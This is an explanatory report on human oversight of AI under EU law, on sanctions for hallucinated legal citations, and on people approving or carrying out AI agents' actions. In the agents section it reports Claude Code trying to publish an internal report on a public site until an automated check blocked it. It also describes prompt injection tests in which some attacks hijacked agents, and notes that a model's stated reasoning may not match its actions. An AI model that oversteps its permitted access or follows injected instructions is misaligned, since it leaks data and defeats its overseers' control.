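Article 14 binds the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended in July 2026, lists what an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

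- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt

Recruitment software that ranks applicants would therefore have to let a recruiter reject the ranking, but the provider doesn't have to make sure that any recruiter does.

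Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to the deployer, the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority. Article 26(2), quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A trainee who needs a manager's permission to overrule the software lacks that authority. Article 26(2) does not mention time, but an overseer who has to approve 400 files in a day hardly has the necessary support.

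Neither provision puts a duty on the overseer as an individual. An employee who approves every output without looking at it has not personally breached Article 14 or 26. The employer may have, and may discipline the employee under the employment contract. However, a deployer can be a natural person, so a self-employed recruiter who uses a high-risk system at work would need to be competent to oversee it.

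Organisations can't avoid these duties just by adding a person to the process. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission wrote that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because a person's involvement changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use.

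Article 6(3) still lets providers exempt a system on the Annex III list by judging for themselves that it poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system meant only to support them, and that no authority reviews the provider's judgement before the system goes on sale.

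### Awareness of automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. A paragraph in the manual would probably achieve little, because Skitka's students kept following wrong prompts after being told that they had to verify them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice is not legally enough either, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

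Many causes of automation bias, such as workload and tiredness, are outside the provider's control. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26 as giving deployers a duty similar to the provider's for the causes that deployers can influence. This reading is plausible, but Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias.

Breaches can lead to large fines but will be hard to prove. One wrong approval may be an ordinary mistake, so an authority would need evidence from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material and the time stamps in the system's log. A log showing 400 approvals, each made in six seconds, would be strong evidence of a breach.

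Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider treats recruitment software as fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 per cent. An overseer who accepts this result may be deferring to the software, or may reasonably think that a difference of one applicant proves nothing. EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's threshold.

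### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Express duties of independent checking like this are rare, and none of the published military targeting rules described earlier contains one.

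However, "separately" describes only how the two people work, so they may still use the same evidence. If the same strong resemblance misleads them both, the second check adds no more than the repeated database searches did before the Belgrade embassy bombing.

How the deployer organises the checks also matters. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, compares two methods in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In a sequential check, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In a parallel check, neither person knows what the other decided. The parallel method fits the word "separately" better, because one person's judgement can't influence the other's.

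The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate there. A police force can't exempt itself, since the exception needs a basis in law. But a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the second check is especially important there, and a broad national exception would remove it.

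### The military exclusion and the new dates

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act. If a stadium is allowed to use facial recognition to turn away banned fans, two people will have to confirm each match, but the Act places no such duty on an army that uses a face match to choose whom to kill. Software that moves from an army to a police force comes under the Act because its use is no longer exclusively military.

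For civilian systems, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, has postponed the oversight duties. The legislators' reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, gives these dates:

| Duty | Applies from |
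|---|---|
| Supporting staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Oversight of systems with a use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Oversight of older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems in use before the relevant date come under the oversight rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore keep using an old recruitment program for years without appointing an overseer under Article 26.

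The literacy duty is the only one in the table that already applies. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

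The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it much harder for an organisation to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign each decision. It did so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman credit after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA described the method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

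The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could not have learned the reasons for it, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring logic and the bank generally would not have known it. The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

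Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank employee simply signs off on the outcome the score indicates. The court did not specify how often a bank must depart from the scores before it stops "drawing strongly" on them. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. The same score could fall outside Article 22 if lenders treated it as one consideration among several.

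Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make what the GDPR counts as an automated decision. Even a trained overseer with full authority might follow the system's score in nearly every case.

### How regulators recognise real involvement

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human oversight of an automated decision must be more than a "token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. The 2025 EDPS paper, which does not offer a legal interpretation, takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Operators need a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting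 the outcome to be fair.

The paper's examples show how an organisation can take these away without changing anyone's formal powers. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software that sorted jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the software, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported. Staff were supposed to review the resulting debt notices, but targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued.

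The EDPS recommends that auditors examine how much operators depend on the system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. If the system were right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer would follow it just as often, so the figure doesn't prove that the officers were careless. Auditors need to compare the rate of agreement with the system's accuracy, or test the operators with planted errors.

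The EDPS suggests that organisations presume a process is automated when its operators rely heavily on recommendations, and design their safeguards accordingly. Under that approach, an organisation would have to show that its reviewers affect decisions.

### Lawyers who file invented citations

Lawyers have a much more concrete duty to check AI output. Generative AI can "hallucinate" court cases or quotations that look real but do not exist. The first prominent US example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a brief cited seven nonexistent cases. *AI Hallucination Sanctions*, by the legal technology company Vaquill, records the $5,000 penalty in that case and the far larger sums later in Oregon.

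| Case | What the lawyers filed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Seven nonexistent cases | $5,000 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, 2025–26 | Citations that AI had invented | $110,204, mostly the other side's fees; claims dismissed |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, 2026 | 16 invented quotations and five other serious errors | $2,500 |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 2026 | 14 nonexistent cases out of 60 in one brief, and more in later filings | Client lost the case by default; lawyer owes $38,878 |

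A US federal appeals court considered requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but decided in 2024 that existing duties were sufficient. Elrod (2026), writing for the same court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, said that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risk of unchecked AI text. Another federal appeals court held in April 2026 that lawyers must verify citations whatever tools they use, according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*. At least one state has nevertheless added an express rule. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), court filings there must now include a verification that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

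The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) explains that the judge accepted the use of AI for research but insisted that lawyers read the cases they cite. A California appeal court called the duty nondelegable in July 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026). AI review may catch some errors, but it can't replace the lawyer checking the sources.

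Courts have also considered people less directly involved in the mistake. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports on a Delaware lawyer who received a filing containing such errors at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken the rules of professional conduct but fined only the other two, even though the Delaware lawyer had taken responsibility for the errors. A rushed approver can therefore breach the duty and still deserve a lighter penalty.

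Lawyers have no general duty to check their opponents' filings, but failing to notice invented cases can cost them money. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California court awarded nothing to opponents who learned of the fake citations only when the court raised them, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

Penalties have not stopped hallucinated material from reaching the courts. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about such material listed about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026). These totals include cases involving people who represented themselves.

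Lawyers who use specialist software still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. At the lower rate, a lawyer who relied on ten answers would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one hallucination, if the errors were independent. Newer tools may well hallucinate less, but a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes whatever the error rate.

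A lawyer's duty to check the cases cited in a brief is unusually easy to enforce, because anyone can look in the law reports, an independent source, to see whether a case exists, and a named person signs the brief. A person who reviews a fraud score or a proposed target seldom has such a definite answer to compare it with.

### Doctors, and laws outside the EU

Doctors' use of AI has produced far less case law. Under the traditional English test for negligence, a doctor is not liable for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, unless that practice is illogical. This test does not require doctors to verify every AI output. If enough competent doctors followed the software, doing so could become a defence. Woodcock and Dorsey fear a similar shift in war, where fast targeting will change what counts as a reasonable commander.

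Yet experience alone does not protect doctors from an AI system's mistakes. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate. One precaution is for radiologists to record their own judgement before they see the system's.

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some programs that advise doctors are exempt from regulation as medical devices, but only if the doctor can independently review the basis for the program's recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. This gives developers a reason to show the evidence behind a recommendation, but it does not require the doctor to read it.

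Other countries also require human involvement in some automated decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) names Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, whose requirements are less specific than the EU's. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 more explicitly defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". But it permits more automated decisions than EU law does, if the organisation offers safeguards.

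### Whether oversight legitimises bad systems

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. If people cannot correct an algorithm, requiring them to oversee it gives the public a false sense of security. It also lets agencies adopt a faulty system and lets vendors blame the overseer when the system fails. Green proposes that agencies prove that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. That proof would be subject to public review.

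IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, supports the objection. According to the EDPS, the system's providers assumed that doctors would catch its mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. The EDPS also describes a study in which 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

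One reply is that the AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards for data quality, accuracy and risk management as well as human oversight, so oversight does not substitute for a good system. Article 14 is partly for risks that remain after providers have met those other requirements. The Commission's draft guidelines and the SCHUFA judgment also give organisations less reason to add a token reviewer, because a reviewer's signature does not lower a system's risk class and may not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

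Another reply is that removing the person could be worse, because a claimant whose circumstances the designers never considered needs someone with the power to make an exception. This is convincing only if the person has that power in practice, and the Polish advisers often did not.

Green's proposal is compatible with keeping the overseer. An organisation could test its reviewers with planted errors before it introduces a system, and publish the results. If the reviewers miss most of the errors, the organisation should not count them as a safeguard, and the system has to be good enough to use without them. The EDPS reports a similar proposal by Laux, which includes written justification for using a system, rotation of overseers and the right to challenge decisions in court.

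### A caseworker and a fraud score

Suppose a caseworker in an EU city's benefits office opens a file with a fraud score of 87 out of 100. The software, which the office has used since early 2026, recommends stopping a mother's payments because tax records show wages she did not report.

The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to reduce or revoke benefits. The GDPR applies now, but because this system is already in use, the office may have until August 2030 to comply with the AI Act, unless the system's design changes significantly after December 2027.

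The score doesn't mean that fraud is 87 per cent likely. Suppose the software screens 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 are committing fraud. It flags 160 of them and 490 (5 per cent) of the 9,800 honest claimants. Only about 25 per cent of the 650 flags are correct. If caseworkers stop payments in 624 of these cases, they agree with the software 96 per cent of the time, and at least 464 honest people lose their benefits.

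With figures like these, the office would struggle to show that its caseworkers make the decisions. SCHUFA passed its score to another company, whereas this office uses its own software, but the court's concern about people avoiding Article 22 applies here too. The office would then need an exception to Article 22. National law may authorise automated decisions to detect fraud, but it must provide safeguards, including the right to human intervention.

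The caseworker's own duty to check comes mainly from employment and administrative law. A phone call and a request for payslips would be an independent check, and might show that the wages date from the year before the mother claimed. Looking at the tax record again would not be independent, because the software has already used it.

Reviewing the 650 files at half an hour each would take 325 hours, or about a month's work for two people. If the office allows three minutes per file, the caseworker has no time to make the call. The accurate entry is then "income not verified", and the caseworker should ask a manager for more time before anyone stops the payments.

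## Approving or carrying out what an AI agent asks

The caseworker in the benefits office had one score to check. An AI agent handling the same case might request the tax record, write to the claimant, compare payslips and stop the payments, asking a person for permission at some steps or none. Most oversight rules are written for a system that gives one output to one person, who then decides. But people who work with agents either approve steps the agents propose or carry out tasks they assign.

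### Many steps and many requests

Errors accumulate over a long series of steps. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, an agent completes 20 steps without a mistake about 82 per cent of the time, and 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time. The person who approves step 60 rarely knows whether step 12 was right. Steps that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Copying a customer list to a temporary folder is routine, and so is making a folder public for a colleague, but an agent that does both with the same folder leaks the list.

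*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats recommendation, decision and execution as separate stages and calls for a record of every handoff between agents. An agent can pass through all three stages before anyone checks its work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max* (2026) describes an incident inside the company involving Claude Code, its programming agent. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it.

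The source of a request may be unclear too. An attacker can hide instructions in the emails, invoices and web pages that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Someone who receives a request from a hijacked agent sees the agent's name on it, not the attacker's. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each on programming agents with automated checks. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models, but about 42 succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside a test, the successful attacks could have led to fraud or stolen data.

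### What a permission prompt asks

A permission prompt is an agent's request to take a particular action. In its original default mode, Claude Code asked before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. To answer sensibly, a person has to work out what the action will do, whether the task requires it and whether anyone could undo it.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, includes an example from CodeBuddy, a programming agent made by the Chinese company Tencent. The agent proposes a long command that copies and compresses a database. It adds in plain language that the command will leave the original unchanged, and says where the copy will go.

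The explanation helps people who can't read the command, but it comes from the agent requesting approval. If the agent has picked the wrong database, the explanation will probably repeat the mistake. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. For an independent check, the approver could read the command or ask the colleague who runs the database.

### How often people approve

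Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. Most commands are safe, so these rates alone don't prove carelessness. Anthropic got a better measure by having 1,053 paid professional testers each work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

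Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the dangerous command. The automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers caught only about 5 per cent of the commands that the software missed, so those commands were probably hard for both to spot. The testers also rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

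The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better. But by Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of users have switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual requests. They may reject some plans because of taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people engage more when asked about the whole task.

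In August Anthropic began making auto mode the default for many customers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How negligence law would judge an approver

Negligence law asks whether a reasonable person in the approver's position would have taken more care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the question as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

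*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an agent asks to delete old files from a company's server. Checking whether anyone still uses them takes two minutes and costs about €2. If deleting them has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a €50,000 loss, the expected loss is €100, so the approver should check. If the agent only asks to read a text file, and the chance of the same loss is 1 in a million, the expected loss is €0.05, and approving at once is reasonable.

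Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the formula shows why care should vary between prompts. It also applies to the employer. Spending two minutes on each of 300 prompts would take ten hours, so a company that sends an employee that many in an eight-hour day has made careful review impossible. Employers are generally liable for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, so an injured customer would usually sue the company anyway.

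Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the matter, so an approver could be at fault even if almost everyone clicks "approve". In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Learned Hand's court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios were not yet standard on tugs.

The same reasoning could count against a company that relies on human approval alone. If an affordable automated check catches 89 per cent of dangerous commands and tired employees catch 5 per cent, a court might find the company careless for not using the software. With the software in place, employees could focus on the few requests that would do serious or permanent damage.

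### Official guidance on agents

Singapore's framework recommends much the same division of work. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. The first version appeared in January 2026 and an expanded one in May. The framework is guidance rather than a statute, and its central principle is that organisations and people remain accountable for what their agents do.

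The framework accepts that people can't watch every agent all the time. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data, and for unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice the normal length. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. Reviewers need enough expertise to judge them, so someone who can't program shouldn't be the only person checking an agent's code. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

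IMDA also suggests monitoring how quickly reviewers answer and how often they reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But if managers set a target rejection rate, reviewers could meet it by rejecting harmless requests.

The European Union has no separate rules for AI agents. The European Commission's guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing definitions cover them, so an agent with a high-risk use will come under the same oversight duties as other high-risk systems. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". According to Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems assess agentic systems as a whole. A company therefore probably couldn't escape the rules by dividing recruitment among several agents.

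Since 2 August 2026, there has been a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* notes that the Commission's guidelines on this duty include wording aimed at agents. But Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that people can't learn from a label who is responsible for the content or what to do if it is wrong. Someone who receives an instruction from an agent needs to know both.

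### Who stands behind an agent's instruction

An agent's instruction, like any machine's, has only the authority that an employer, a client or the law gives it. If a warehouse manager tells staff to take their tasks from an agent, the agent has authority to assign only what the manager could. Staff needn't follow it if it tells them to falsify a safety record, because the manager has no authority to order that.

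The organisation can't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent either. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot only answered questions, but the argument would be no better for software that assigns work.

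People who take errands through RentAHuman work for a client rather than an employer. The site's terms make the client responsible for the agent, but that helps workers only if they can find the client. Before accepting, a worker should find out who the client is, what the errand is for and how to reach a person if something goes wrong. If the agent doesn't give the client's name, the worker should decline.

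The worker also remains responsible for their own conduct. Suppose an agent pays one person to photograph a house, a second to find out when the owner is away and a third to collect a parcel from the porch. Each errand may look innocent, and a person who knows nothing of a planned theft would usually lack criminal intent. But someone who recognises the plan and continues can't use the agent's instruction as an excuse, just as they couldn't use a stranger's.

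### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 contains the most detailed European rules for people who take work from software. It covers platforms that organise paid work at customers' request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that the model has spread from food delivery and taxis to cleaning, care and translation.

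Under the directive, a platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated decisions, and every two years it must evaluate how those decisions affect workers. The overseers need the competence, training and authority to override the system. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job, which the AI Act does not. Such protection would have helped the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides, although the directive doesn't cover employment offices.

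Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Workers have a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and to a contact person to discuss it with. If the platform closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. A worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

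These rules still allow token human involvement. The directive requires a human decision but sets no minimum time for it, so an employee could approve 200 account closures in an hour. The written reasons would make token approvals easier to expose, because a worker could compare them with the facts of the case.

The directive also doesn't cover every workplace that an agent manages. RentAHuman might qualify if it organises the work and uses automated systems to make decisions about workers, but a site that only displays listings might not. An ordinary shop with an AI manager, like the one in San Francisco, wouldn't be covered even if it were in Europe, because it isn't a platform. Its staff would have to rely on employment law, data protection law and, eventually, the AI Act.

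Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), published the next day. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have implemented parts of it. In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not yet published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

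Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their state has adopted it. A courier in Milan may therefore be able to demand that a human decide on an account closure, while one in Berlin may have to rely on older law, such as the GDPR. The Commission can take states that miss the deadline to court, where they can be fined, but that does little to help a courier who has just lost an account.

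### The right to refuse dangerous work

An app can also pressure workers without threatening to dismiss them. Workers in several countries told Human Rights Watch that ratings, bonuses and similar incentives had pushed them to accept unsafe jobs. The directive forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

A 1989 EU directive on safety at work gives employees a more general protection. They must not suffer any disadvantage for leaving a dangerous area when the danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable. A delivery rider whose app sends them across a flooded bridge could turn back, even if the app still marked the route as safe. But the directive doesn't cover self-employed people, so whether a rider has this right can depend on their legal status. The Platform Work Directive helps by presuming that workers are employees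 when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls them.

The right to refuse dangerous work is narrow in the United States too. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen through which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. The Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, if they have no reasonable alternative and lack time to call in an inspector. Where possible, they must first ask the employer to remove the danger. A worker who misjudges the situation may still face discipline. A worker supervised by an AI agent also needs to know which person to ask, because a message to the agent may not reach anyone who can stop the work.

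### A clerk and an urgent payment

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent sends an accounts clerk a message saying that a new supplier must receive €40,000 at once or a delivery will not leave. The invoice is attached, and the supplier is already in the company's database.

The message could be correct, but the agent could also have misread a quotation as an invoice, or a fraudster could have planted the request in an email that the agent read. The clerk can't tell which from the message, and asking the agent to confirm would only produce the same claim. Checking the database doesn't help either if the agent created the supplier's entry from the invoice.

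| What the clerk should confirm | Evidence that depends on the agent | Separate channel |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with authority approved the purchase | The agent's message | A call to the purchasing manager |
| The supplier is genuine | The new database entry | The public company register |
| The payment is due | The attached invoice | The colleague who ordered the goods, and the contract |
| The bank account is the supplier's | The account number on the invoice | A call to the supplier on a number found elsewhere |

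A clerk who makes a call to check a payment request should be the one who starts it. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million after a video call in which fraudsters had used AI to imitate colleagues. The call seemed to confirm the request independently, but the fraudsters had set it up.

The bank provides another partial check. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer. This catches an account in someone else's name, but not one that a fraudster has opened for a company with a convincing name.

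These checks might take half an hour. If the debt is real and the company pays one day late at 10 per cent annual interest, the delay costs about €11. The late delivery might cost more, but the purchasing manager can weigh that once the clerk calls. If nobody with authority answers, the clerk should hold the payment.

If the clerk pays a fraudster without checking, the company will usually bear the loss. The fraudster owes the money but has probably disappeared. The bank generally has no duty to refund a company for a payment its clerk authorised, although some countries protect consumers and very small businesses. The company might have a claim against the agent's supplier if the contract promised protection against such attacks.

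Whether the company can recover anything from the clerk depends on national law and on how careless the clerk was. German courts generally spare an employee who was only slightly negligent, split the loss between employer and employee for ordinary negligence, and often make a grossly negligent employee pay in full. In 2019 a Scottish court rejected Peebles Media Group's claim against a former employee who had paid more than £190,000 to fraudsters posing as her boss. She had received no training on this kind of fraud.

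A clerk who ignored a written rule to call every new supplier, despite being trained, would be in a weaker position and might lose the job. If managers had instead told the clerk to pay every request from the agent within five minutes, the loss would result mainly from their decision. The clerk should keep a note of that instruction and any objection to it.

### The clerk and the soldier

A clerk and a drone crew acting on an AI agent's instructions both need to know which person authorized those instructions. But the clerk can refuse at much less risk, because an employee who wrongly disobeys may be disciplined or dismissed, while a soldier who disobeys a lawful order can go to prison. The soldier's legal duty to obey is also why superior orders can sometimes be a defense for a soldier but not for a clerk who knowingly helps with a fraud.

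A bank can occasionally recall a transfer, and money can compensate a company for its loss, but nobody can reverse a strike on an occupied house. A soldier asked to approve a strike therefore has much more reason to check than a clerk asked to approve a payment, but often has less opportunity. The clerk can telephone the supplier, while a drone crew has no way to call the people in the building. If a purchasing agent's message arrives at 03:15, the clerk can leave it until the manager comes to work. A crew that receives a task at that hour may have to find an officer to confirm it before a target vehicle drives away.
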